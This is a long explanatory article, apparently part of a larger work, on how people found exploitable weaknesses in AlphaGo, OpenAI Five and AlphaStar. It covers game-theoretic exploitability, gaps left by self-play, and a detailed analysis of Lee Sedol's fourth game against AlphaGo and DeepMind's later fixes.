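# How people found weaknesses in AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

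## What an exploit is, and why a system that beats champions can have one

Between 2016 and 2019 three computer programs, AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, reached the level of top human players at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Each also lost games to people who found something it handled badly. The contrast is sharpest in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. Five days later OpenAI, which built the program, let the public play against it for a long weekend. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one team beat it ten times, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

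A program can beat champions and still lose to a weaker team, because a match against champions tests it against only one very good way of playing. The program may do much worse against a different way of playing, and a weaker team may be the one to find it.

### The three programs

DeepMind, a Google company, built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes likely moves, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. A search procedure uses both to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (RealKM's 2016 review of the paper).

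OpenAI Five controlled a whole Dota 2 team with five copies of one network. It learned over ten months without any human games and played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 playable characters.

AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player gathers resources and commands an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. It learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against a large group of other agents. DeepMind (2019) reported that by October 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

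### Policies and self-play

A policy is the rule a program uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In these programs, neural networks supply the policy. OpenAI Five's policy gave each available action a probability, and the program drew one at random according to those probabilities. It could therefore act differently in identical situations, so an opponent could not rely on repeating the same keystrokes to beat it again.

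A policy changes during training. Once the developers stop training it, the policy is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns and every opponent faces the same one. A frozen policy that loses to a plan remains just as vulnerable to it in later games. The esports site WIN.gg reported in *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* that OpenAI had disabled learning for the public games and that human teams responded by repeating whatever had worked.

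All three programs owed much of their strength to self-play, in which a system learns from games against current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play supplies opponents that improve at the same pace as the program, and it produces far more experience than any human could gather. In its announcement of the win over OG, OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota.

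Even 45,000 years of self-play covers only the situations that the copies lead each other into. Out-of-distribution play is play that leads to situations that were rare or absent in the network's training games. OpenAI wrote in *More on Dota 2* that an earlier bot, which played one against one, could be "confused in situations very different from what it's seen". To give OpenAI Five broader practice, the developers randomly varied the characters, their starting strength and their equipment between training games, because they expected human opponents to use a wide variety of strategies.

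### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has a precise measure of how badly a policy can do. It is simplest to apply to two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Go and one-on-one StarCraft II are such games, and so is Dota 2 if each team counts as one player.

Hold one side's policy fixed and look for the strategy that scores highest against it. That strategy is the best response. Its score alone does not tell us much, since some games favour one side from the start, so we compare it with the value of the game, which is the score that side would get if both sides played perfectly. The difference is the policy's exploitability:

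exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the fixed policy, and the maximum runs over every strategy σ the opponent could use. The term u(σ, π) is the opponent's expected score against π, and v is the value of the game to the opponent, which is its expected score when both sides play perfectly. Where the two sides have different positions, as Black and White do in Go, one can calculate exploitability for each side and average the two results. A policy with an exploitability of zero need not win often, but no opponent can expect to score more than v against it.

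In rock-paper-scissors, which is small enough to work through, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetrical, so its value is 0. Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent's strategy | Opponent's expected score per round |
|---|---|
| Always rock | (0.50 × 0) + (0.25 × −1) + (0.25 × 1) = 0 |
| Always paper | (0.50 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × −1) = 0.25 |
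| Always scissors | (0.50 × −1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) = −0.25 |

Any mixture of the three throws scores a weighted average of these results, so no opponent can do better than throwing paper every time. This best response scores 0.25 a round, and the value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Yet the player would look respectable in a tournament. On average, it breaks even with opponents who throw paper and scissors equally often, beats those who throw scissors more often than paper, and loses only to those who throw paper more often than scissors.

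The same definition of exploitability applies to real games, but in a game as large as Go it can't be calculated exactly, because nobody can list every strategy against AlphaGo and pick the best. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that one form of two-player poker, with about 10^14 decision points, is barely within reach of an exact calculation, while Go has roughly 10^170. People can still look for a strategy that works, and its score gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well. The search is easier in principle when the program's policy is fixed because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, the opponent is then part of the environment and the game becomes a problem for a single learner. Humans who try one plan after another against a frozen program are working on the same problem by hand.

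Results against strong opponents are a poor guide to an agent's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent at Leduc poker, a miniature game for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. An opponent close to perfect play won 0.72 points a game from the agent. A best response would have won about 2.4 points a game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response would have won from an opponent that acted at random. The near-perfect opponent won less because it played soundly without trying to exploit this agent's mistakes.

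But exploitability doesn't distinguish between weaknesses that are hard to exploit and those that are easy. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever sequence of moves is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that resigns every game immediately, although the first is plainly the better player. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. For human challengers, the nearest equivalent is the number of games and the amount of study they need before they start to win.

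### Why self-play can leave gaps

Self-play often removes weaknesses by itself, because a copy that finds a flaw will win, and the next version will have to correct it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that training tends to find the easily discovered exploits. The remaining weaknesses are those that the program's own copies had no occasion to exploit.

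If training generates only opponents who prefer scissors to paper, the player who throws rock half the time will beat all of them on average. Further training will push it to throw rock even more often, because that raises its score against those opponents, but this also increases its exploitability. If it ends up throwing only rock, an opponent who always throws paper will win every round.

Strategies can also beat one another in a cycle. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play relies on an assumption that a version which beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, where A always beats C if A beats B and B beats C, but not in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always throws rock, the second learns to throw paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each version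 always beats the one before it, but after three rounds of apparent progress the program has returned to its first strategy.

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a broad class of symmetric two-player games splits into a transitive part, in which one rating per player predicts the results, and a cyclic part, in which wins over some opponents balance losses to others. A rating that rises during training reflects the transitive part well, but a program with a very high rating can still be part of a cycle in which an opponent it has never met would beat it. They say such cycles often arise in games like StarCraft and poker, because players act at the same time or cannot see everything.

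Developers knew about this problem. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, so that it would not forget how to handle older strategies. In fictitious self-play, another remedy, the agent trains against an even mixture of all its earlier versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this prevents the cycles, but that many of the games are against opponents too weak to teach the agent much. DeepMind went further with AlphaStar by adding exploiter agents, whose task was to find weaknesses in other agents. Each remedy widens the set of opponents, but none can guarantee that the set includes the next strategy a person will think of.

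Even a superhuman Go program can have an exploit, although Go ought to be a safer case because both players see the whole board and take turns. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play has been proved to converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind. In a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so exploitability is zero. But Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a policy trained only to beat one fixed opponent, that defeated a superhuman Go program while losing to human amateurs. They say the convergence results apply to idealised versions of self-play. A real program trains for a limited time on a tiny share of the possible positions, and the proof does not establish how its network will judge the rest.

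### A loss, a surprise and an exploit

A human can also beat such a program without exposing a gap of this sort, simply by being the stronger player. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its public games against professionals at The International, the main annual Dota 2 tournament, and its developers later accepted that the program had not been as good as the best humans. The humans' better general play is enough to explain such a result, and more training of the usual kind may be enough to fix the weakness.

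In a surprise, a move or plan leads to a position that the program misjudges, and the human wins one game. This is good evidence that the program can fail, but the win may have depended on a rare position, an unlucky choice by the program, or a level of skill that the player could not reach again. The number of games played also matters. If a program loses one game in two hundred for no particular reason, a thousand challengers playing one game each will win about five games, and those wins will look like discoveries to the winners.

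An exploit is a way of playing that repeatedly beats a system by using a specific weakness, even when the player is weaker overall. Repeated wins are evidence of an exploit because they are unlikely to come from luck. A player with a one in two hundred chance of winning each game would win five in a row about once in 320 billion attempts. Even a much stronger player, with a one in five chance, would do it about once in 3,000. A streak alone doesn't prove there is an exploit, though, because it could also come from superior skill.

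The everyday meaning of "exploit" is therefore narrower than the formal one. Exploitability counts every point an opponent can gain above the value of the game, including points gained through better all-round play. OpenAI allowed for both exploits and other ways of winning when it said the public games would test how far OpenAI Five was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". To separate exploits from general strength, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which their adversary beats the program, the program beats ordinary opponents, and those opponents beat the adversary. General strength cannot explain all three results. This test is harder to apply to human challengers, because the people who beat these programs were often excellent players. The most useful substitute is to check whether weaker players can also win by copying the method.

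### What to ask of each case

If the policy was frozen between games, later challengers could build on what earlier ones had learned. If the developers retrained or replaced the program between games, a method that stopped working may have been a real exploit that they removed, and a method that was never tried again against the same version is hard to classify.

We also need to know how many tries people had. A professional in a five-game match has to spend the early games finding out how the program plays, and any failed experiment may lose them the match. Thousands of players over several days can lose almost every game and keep looking for something that works. Finding no exploit in the short match is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in the long trial.

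Games are more likely to reveal a program's weaknesses if the players know they are facing a program. They can then try plans that would be foolish against a person, and can study recordings of the program's earlier games. Players who think their opponent is human will mostly play normally, so even a large number of games may contain few real attempts to find a weakness.

It also matters whether anyone won again in the same way. A repeat win is most informative when a different, preferably weaker, player beats the same version of the program. If nobody had the chance to try, even a striking single win doesn't settle whether the method was an exploit.

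## Lee Sedol's fourth game against AlphaGo, March 2016

Lee Sedol, who held 18 international titles according to Fortune (2016), played his fourth game against AlphaGo in Seoul on 13 March 2016. He had already lost the five-game match by losing the first three games, but the organisers had arranged to play all five whatever the score. He won the fourth game after AlphaGo misjudged a fight in the centre of the board, and he lost the fifth.

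In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them, which requires filling every empty point next to a connected group. These empty points are the group's liberties, and a group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Under Chinese rules, which applied in Seoul, each side scores its stones on the board plus the empty points it surrounds, and White gets 7.5 extra points for going second. Players often mark out a large, loosely enclosed area, called a framework, long before it is secure. The opponent can invade it by keeping a group alive inside or by cutting apart the stones that surround it.

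### Fan Hui's two wins

AlphaGo had lost to a professional before. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion, in a match that DeepMind announced as a 5–0 win, but Silver and colleagues list ten games. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour and then overtime periods of 30 seconds. Fan won two of the five informal games by resignation, one with Black on 5 October and one with White on 9 October.

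The informal games were much faster. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* explains that the two sides played them in the afternoons, entirely in 30-second overtime. Fan had chosen these conditions, and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. Short time limits leave AlphaGo's search less time to correct a bad initial evaluation, although they hurt a human player too. AlphaGo's two losses show that a professional ranked well below Lee could beat it at speed. The published results don't show whether Fan won both games in a similar way, so the losses are not evidence of an exploit.

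### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations selectively and spends more effort on moves that look promising. It ran a large number of simulations from the current position. Each simulation followed one line of play down a tree of positions that earlier simulations had built up, and at every step it took the move with the highest value of

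Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through the move. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it before the search examines it. N is the total number of visits so far to all moves in this position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so in a long enough search the choice depends mostly on Q.

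The priors came from a policy network that Silver and colleagues trained on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move, and was right 57% of the time on games it had not seen. They had also trained a stronger network through self-play, but AlphaGo performed better with priors from the network trained on human games. They suggest this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one.

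When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo estimated who was winning in two ways. The value network evaluated the position directly. A rollout played the game out to the end, using a much simpler policy for both sides, and recorded the winner. The rollout policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but it predicted the expert's move only 24% of the time. AlphaGo averaged the two estimates, then updated Q and the visit count for every move along the line.

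When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. It kept searching while the opponent was thinking, then started its next search from the part of the tree below the opponent's reply.

### What a very low prior does

If a move has a prior of 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) and the search has never tried it, its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √N, using c = 5, the value Silver and colleagues used against Fan Hui. AlphaGo counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so a difference of 0.02 in Q equals one percentage point in the chance of winning.

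| Visits to the position (N) | Bonus of the untried move | Equivalent in winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 8 percentage points |

These bonuses compete with those of other moves. Suppose a favoured move has a prior of 0.5 and has received half of the visits. After 100 visits to the position, its bonus is about 0.49, roughly a hundred times that of the untried move. After 100,000 visits, its bonus has fallen to about 0.016, which is smaller than the untried move's. The search may then try the untried move, but nine visits bring that move's bonus down to 0.016 as well. To get more visits after that, it must have a Q about as good as the favoured move's.

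Nine visits were too few for a close examination. AlphaGo added the position after a move to its search tree only when the move had received more than about 40 visits. Until then, the search could evaluate that position and run rollouts from it, but it did not compare the possible replies one by one. A move whose strength depends on an exact sequence several moves long can easily look bad after so few visits.

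This problem gets worse deeper in the search, where positions receive fewer visits. The position one move ahead may receive 100,000 visits, but a position six or eight moves ahead may receive 100 or none. AlphaGo could therefore play towards a position for several turns without thoroughly searching an unlikely reply that was strong there.

The example shows how the rule works, but it can't reproduce the search in Seoul because DeepMind had improved both networks and the search since the Fan Hui match and may have changed the constants. Even the earlier version rescaled the policy network's probabilities before the search used them, so the formula would not have used a raw figure of 1 in 10,000.

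### The game up to move 78

Lee had tried a different approach in each of the first three games. Yoo Changhyuk, one of the professionals quoted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, thought Lee had played difficult moves in the first game to unsettle AlphaGo, then played safely in the second and headed for the endgame. In the third, Lee started a huge all-or-nothing fight. AlphaGo won all three games.

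Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match in English, thought Lee had been trying the same strategy since the second game, according to Garlock, his fellow commentator and the managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. Lee would take secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a big framework, and then jump into it. Go players call this style amashi, and White usually plays it. If Redmond is right, the plan failed at least once before it worked. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), summarising a report in *Wired*, also notes that the fourth game resembled an earlier one in which Lee had made a key mistake.

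Lee played White in the fourth game. For the first half, the plan seemed to be failing again. AlphaGo had a strong position, and Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo* estimates its lead at about ten points, normally a comfortable margin between top players. Much of AlphaGo's prospective territory was in the centre. Lee's hopes depended on the White stones there and on any weakness in the Black stones around them.

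On move 78, counting both players' moves, Lee placed a white stone near the middle of the board, at column L, row 11. The move was a wedge, a stone played in the gap between two enemy stones that threatens to cut them apart. A successful cut would have broken up the framework that AlphaGo's lead depended on.

Wedges are common, and Black can often just capture the stone. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Go players discussed on the day why Lee's wedge was different. One of them pointed to a follow-up at K11 that worked together with a fight further out, where a net (a loose enclosure that traps stones without touching them) became possible. A reply that solved one of these problems for Black could leave the other. The same player noted that Redmond had not anticipated the wedge and had taken AlphaGo's previous move, 77, for an attempt to simplify the position.

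### AlphaGo's reply and the collapse

AlphaGo replied at K10. Solomon and Kirby, two amateurs in the same thread, thought that L10 was stronger and would have made the game much harder for Lee. L10 was not obvious to everyone, even with time to look. Another member reported that An Younggil, a professional who had been following the game, said he had not seen it. AlphaGo spent about a minute on its reply, its usual time, according to a chart of move times that a third member posted.

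Hassabis tweeted during the game, and his account of the mistake changed as he learned more. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* quotes his first message, which said that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". He then corrected this, saying that the mistake came at move 79 and that AlphaGo recognised it only at about move 87. NPR (2016) quotes a third message, in which he explained that words like "thought" and "realisation" referred only to the output of the value network: "It was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87."

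This last message is the most useful because it describes a measurement. AlphaGo ran a new search for each of moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before its estimate fell. For eight moves, counting both sides, the value network favoured AlphaGo even though its position was deteriorating.

Once the estimate had fallen, AlphaGo's play got worse. Commentators could not tell at first whether its baffling moves were mistakes or unusual ideas that would turn out well, as had happened earlier in the week. They were mistakes, probably because AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, with no credit for losing by less. A human who is slightly behind usually plays solid moves and waits for an error. If AlphaGo's search found that every solid move led to a loss, a poor move could score higher because it won in the few simulations where the opponent failed to answer it. Rollouts would add to this effect,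 since their simple policy often misses the right answer. A strong player like Lee rarely misses it, so each such move increased his advantage.

AlphaGo resigned after move 180. The version that played Fan Hui resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%. If DeepMind kept that rule for Seoul, AlphaGo's overall estimate must have stayed above 10% for most of the 93 moves after the drop at move 87. Lee still had to play accurately through all of them. He played part of the game in overtime, having used his full two hours and two of his three extra periods.

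### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from

The usual explanation for AlphaGo's failure is that it gave the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. On the forum, this figure first came from a member who recalled Hassabis giving it in an interview and guessed that it came from the policy network. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own page on the project, puts the chance of Lee playing the move at 1 in 10,000 rather than less, and doesn't name the network that produced the number.

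The policy network is by far the most likely source of the figure, because it was built to produce such probabilities. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, told the writer Nina Haikara that DeepMind had trained this network to mimic the preferences of human experts. If the figure came from there, it estimates how often a strong human would choose L11 in this position. That shows the move was unusual, but doesn't measure how good it was.

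The company's page gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo itself played and which surprised the commentators as much as Lee's wedge did. So a prior this low did not always prevent AlphaGo from finding a move. Move 37 was a candidate for AlphaGo's own next move, at the top of the search tree, where the number of visits is largest and the search eventually tries even a move with a tiny prior a few times. The wedge was an opponent's reply that AlphaGo needed to foresee while choosing move 77 or an earlier move, so it was further down the tree, where the search almost never tries a move with such a low prior.

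### Why the low prior explains only half of the failure

The low prior is a good explanation for why AlphaGo did not predict the wedge. Its search would hardly have explored the one reply that made the position dangerous, so AlphaGo had little basis for avoiding it.

After Lee played the wedge, AlphaGo's search for move 79 started from a board with the White stone already on L11. The probability of Lee playing there no longer entered the formula, which now depended on the priors of Black's possible answers and on how well AlphaGo judged the positions they led to. AlphaGo had a minute to search these and chose the weaker answer, while its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. Failing to predict the wedge does not explain this choice, because a program that had made only that mistake could have recovered.

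One member of the forum suggested a link between the two failures. AlphaGo reused its earlier search, so it would start with a large search tree after an expected move but almost nothing after an unexpected one. It would then have to answer the hardest move of the game with less analysis than usual. This explanation fits the published design, and the effect probably did some harm. AlphaGo might also have done better if it had taken extra time over unexpected moves. Under the published rules, it extended its search when the most visited move differed from the move with the highest Q, but not just because the opponent's move was unexpected.

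Another member replied that more time at move 79 was unlikely to have helped, since the estimate did not fall until move 87. This argument is stronger, because a missing head start would matter most for the first reply and much less for the next three, by which time AlphaGo had searched the new position several times. If too little analysis had been the only problem, the estimate should have begun to fall sooner.

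The more likely cause is that AlphaGo's evaluations were wrong in this kind of position, which could have resulted from the way it was trained. Silver and colleagues trained the value network on 30 million positions from self-play, each with the result of the game it came from. The network learned to predict who would win if AlphaGo's self-play policy played both sides, and its designers used this as a stand-in for who would win under perfect play. The two usually agree. But if White can win only through a sequence that the policy almost never plays, Black wins nearly all the training games from such positions, and the value network learns to favour Black even though White would win under perfect play.

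The training did include unlikely moves. The developers inserted one random legal move into each game, just before the position they recorded, to make the positions more varied. But a random move in Go is nearly always bad. The value network would have learned from millions of examples that strange moves usually hurt the player who makes them, which is poor preparation for evaluating a strange move that works.

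Rollouts were supposed to catch errors of this sort because they play each position to the end instead of relying on a learned estimate. They are least reliable in a fight that depends on one exact sequence, because the policy that selects their moves usually doesn't choose the move an expert would. Silver and colleagues themselves describe evaluation by rollouts as frequently inaccurate. By move 87, enough of the sequence had been played for the value network to evaluate the result correctly, but it was too late to prevent the damage.

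This account of the second failure is an inference from AlphaGo's design. The statements from that day give the value network's output at two points in the game, but not the rollout results or the number of visits L10 received. They show that the evaluation was wrong for several moves, but we can't determine from them how much each component contributed.

### An exploit or a single surprise

In the remarks reported by NPR and beSUCCESS, Lee did not explain how he found the move or describe the wedge as an attempt to confuse the program. He talked about what the win meant to him, saying that he had never received so many congratulations for one game and would not exchange the win for anything in the world. Solomon first wondered whether the wedge was a kind of trick play, but withdrew the idea the same day and argued that Lee had played the best move available, which was also the most complicated.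 Analysis with later Go programs has cast doubt on whether the move was sound.

Some people close to the match thought Lee was learning how AlphaGo played. Song Taegon, a Korean professional who commentated on the game, said afterwards that Lee seemed able to read the program better and predicted a closer fifth game. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the loss that because AlphaGo improved through self-play, it was hard to know where the "holes in its knowledge" were, and a strong player might be able to push it into one. He added that DeepMind had trouble finding such weaknesses through internal tests alone. NPR reported that the team admitted its programmers were not good enough at Go to find them.

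The fifth game, on 15 March, was the closest thing to a second test of Lee's method. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's official commentary on the game, Fan recalls that many people thought another win would mean Lee had found the key to beating AlphaGo. The players would normally have drawn for colours, but Lee asked for Black. He had won with White, which was also the colour AlphaGo preferred, and he wanted to show that he could win with Black too. The choice was sporting, but it made the game a worse test of his method, because with White he could have repeated as much of the fourth game as AlphaGo allowed.

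Lee kept the general plan in the fifth game and opened by taking territory in the corners. For a while it looked as though he had found another weakness. Redmond compared AlphaGo's move 48 to its mistake in the fourth game, and at move 58 AlphaGo played an exchange that let Lee capture a group of its stones. Fan, who had access to the program's data, found that AlphaGo was "not confused the way it had been in game 4". Its estimated chance of winning had barely changed, because it valued what it could gain elsewhere by giving up the stones. The estimate held up this time, passing 70% by move 68 and reaching 92% at move 144, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

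Lee's win was therefore a surprise, but the match doesn't show that it was an exploit. The game exposed a weakness, since AlphaGo badly misjudged the position for several moves and lost after leading. But Lee won only once, and he was among the best players in the world, so his general strength may largely explain the win. A player with a one in five chance of beating AlphaGo in any game would win at least one game out of five about 67% of the time, without knowing its weaknesses.

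The match does not rule out an exploit either. Lee had only one game left to repeat his win, and he changed colours for it. Even with the program unchanged, he could not count on reaching the same position again, because randomness in its rollouts and evaluations could lead the search to a different move. Weaker players could not copy him because AlphaGo was not available to the public, and Redmond was still looking forward to the day when professionals could play it at home. Years later, researchers searched systematically for repeatable wins against Go programs by training other programs to find them.

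## Whether the wedge was sound, and what DeepMind changed, 2016 to 2017

Professionals praised the wedge before anyone had worked out whether it was sound. On the day of the game, Redmond called it "really brilliant", according to beSUCCESS, and the Chinese champion Gu Li reportedly called it a divine move, a name that stuck. Within a day, other professionals had found a reply that seems to defeat it, so the wedge was probably unsound and Black could have kept the lead.

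### The refutation

White's wedge at L11 stands between black stones at K11 and M11. An Younggil soon posted the line he considered strongest for Black, which starts with a reply at L10, directly below the wedge. Solomon and Kirby discussed this line on their forum.

1. Black plays L10. The wedge stone now has one liberty, so Black threatens to capture it.
2. White leaves it there and plays J11, which attacks the black stone at K11 from the other side.
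3. Black plays J10 and blocks White's way down the board.
4. White plays G11, which puts two black stones at F11 and F12 in atari.
5. Black saves them by playing F10.
6. White plays K12, which leaves K11 with one liberty.
7. Black plays G10 and completes an unbroken row of stones from E10 to J10.

White can still capture K11, and the fight then moves lower down the board. But Kim Myungwan, a nine-dan professional (the highest rank), examined the same line on the American Go Association's broadcast and concluded that White did not get enough from it. Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese professional, also looked for a good continuation for White after L10 and found none.

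Black's last move in this line, G10, is easy to miss. An amateur on the forum first thought White could break out after L10, then realised he had overlooked G10. So Black had to find L10 and also see, several moves ahead, that G10 would stop White from breaking out.

The professionals did not all agree at first. One forum member had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, had found variations that favoured Lee, but he gave no moves. Even L10 might not have ended the game at once. In another variation, which Kirby found on a Go site, White gives up the centre, takes about 10 points from Black at the top and gains about 15 on the right. According to the site, White would be in some difficulty but could play on.

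Analysis with later programs supports the professionals who doubted the wedge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo, an open-source program, and found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead as Black after move 78.

Black may not even have needed L10. In 2018 Leela Zero, another open-source program, chose AlphaGo's reply at K10 even after a million simulations. It matched AlphaGo's moves until move 83, where it chose L14 instead of AlphaGo's N8, and then won as Black against a copy of itself. One self-play game isn't proof, but it suggests that AlphaGo could still have recovered after K10.

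### Why an unsound move can win

If Black is winning, every White move loses against perfect play, so by that standard the wedge was no worse than the alternatives. But White's moves differed in how likely AlphaGo was to respond incorrectly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet move gives White a 5% chance of winning, while the wedge gives White a 60% chance if Black answers wrongly and 2% if Black answers correctly. White should play the wedge if Black is more than about 5% likely to go wrong. Lee was behind, so he had a reason to take this gamble that a player comfortably ahead would not have.

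An unsound move can be part of the best response to a program that tends to answer it wrongly. The refutation shows that the wedge was weaker as a Go move, but AlphaGo still failed to answer it correctly.

Lee described the move as a last resort, and the praise for it puzzled him. In the press conference remarks that Kirby translated, he said he had expected to gain more easily in the centre, had feared another loss, and could find no move other than 78.

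Lee's later comments put more weight on AlphaGo's mistake. After retiring in November 2019, he attributed the win to a "bug" in the program's response to his "tricky" play, according to The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019). Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him as saying that Fine Art, a Chinese program that humans could hardly beat even with a two-stone head start, still had a bug of this kind, and that when it lost, it did so "in a strange way". In a June 2020 television appearance, covered in Kim's *Lee Sedol*, he attributed the win to luck.

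These accounts are mostly consistent. Lee was running out of options, set AlphaGo the hardest problem he could find, and was lucky that it failed. Korean commentators noticed during the game that he was playing differently than he would against a person, so he may well have been looking for weaknesses. But he did not claim in any of these remarks to have known in advance that AlphaGo would mishandle this kind of position.

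### Aja Huang's diagnosis

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the failure in a lecture at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. Universiteit Leiden's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) covers the lecture but not his remarks about the fourth game. Those come from the Go forum Life in 19x19. A member called wineandgolover passed on the news in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, and another member posted notes on the recording.

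Huang's slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The first was a horizon effect, which occurs when a search stops before it reaches the moves that decide a fight. AlphaGo would then have evaluated positions in which the damage had not yet appeared. The second was a weakness in the value network, whose training set may have contained too few similar positions. The two could have acted together, since a good value network can recognise danger beyond the search, and a deep enough search can correct a poor value network's errors.

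The slide ended with a note that the problem was "fixed in the latest version". Huang said the current AlphaGo answered the wedge correctly. The member who took the notes had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program for longer.

A correct answer in one famous position is weak evidence that DeepMind had fixed the broader weakness. The program might still have misjudged a similar fight elsewhere on the board, or one that depended on a different sequence. Someone in the audience asked how many more weaknesses like this one AlphaGo had, but the notes don't include an answer.

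### How often AlphaGo had "delusions"

David Silver later used the word "delusions" for errors in AlphaGo's evaluation of a position that could persist for tens of moves. Hsu (2020) summarises an interview in which Silver said they appeared in roughly one game in five. Before the match, Silver had correctly predicted that AlphaGo might lose one game this way.

DeepMind therefore knew before Seoul that AlphaGo had a problem of this kind. This is compatible with Silver's remark after the fourth game that internal tests made weaknesses hard to find, because the team could know how often delusions occurred without knowing which positions would cause the next one.

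At a rate of one game in five, AlphaGo would have one delusion per five-game match on average, even against an opponent with no special method for causing them. Lee's win is therefore less surprising than it would be if AlphaGo had almost never made such mistakes, though he still had to reach such a position and play well enough to profit from it.

### How more self-play was meant to remove them

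Silver's remedy was more reinforcement learning, meaning trial-and-error training through self-play. In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Doggers quotes him as arguing that the only way to remove all the errors from a complex system is to give it "the ability to correct its own errors".

Suppose the value network gives Black a 70% chance of winning in a position where White can force a win. If self-play games reach that position and White often finds the winning sequence, Black will win far fewer than 70% of those games. Training then lowers the network's estimate. The next version is more likely to avoid the position as Black and to play toward it as White, which produces more games that test the new estimate.

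The correction depends on White finding the winning sequence. More training gives the copies more chances to find it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Silver accepted that correcting one error could introduce another. He answered that, in a two-player game like Go, continued self-improvement leads to perfect play if the program can store a separate value for every position. No program can do that for Go, so we can't infer from his argument how many errors remain after a given amount of training.

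DeepMind applied this approach most fully in AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play without human games, and then in AlphaZero, which did the same for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to Hsu, DeepMind developed AlphaZero partly to remove the holes.

Silver described a test of the repair in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. DeepMind used 100 positions that had produced delusions, and by the end of its training AlphaZero evaluated all of them correctly. When the interviewer asked whether this had required specific additional training, Silver credited the ordinary learning process.

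This is much better evidence than a correct answer to the wedge alone. DeepMind is less likely to have fixed a hundred positions by accident than one, and if it did not train on them specifically, the improvement should extend to similar positions outside the set. But the set consisted of errors that DeepMind already knew about, so it could not show whether AlphaZero had others of its own. Silver gave no new figure to compare with the old rate of one game in five.

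He also said that when DeepMind restarted the training from new random settings, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. So the success was not a fluke of one training run. But if separate runs learn the same things in the same order, they may also share the errors they have not yet corrected, and comparing the runs would not expose those errors.

### The results of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

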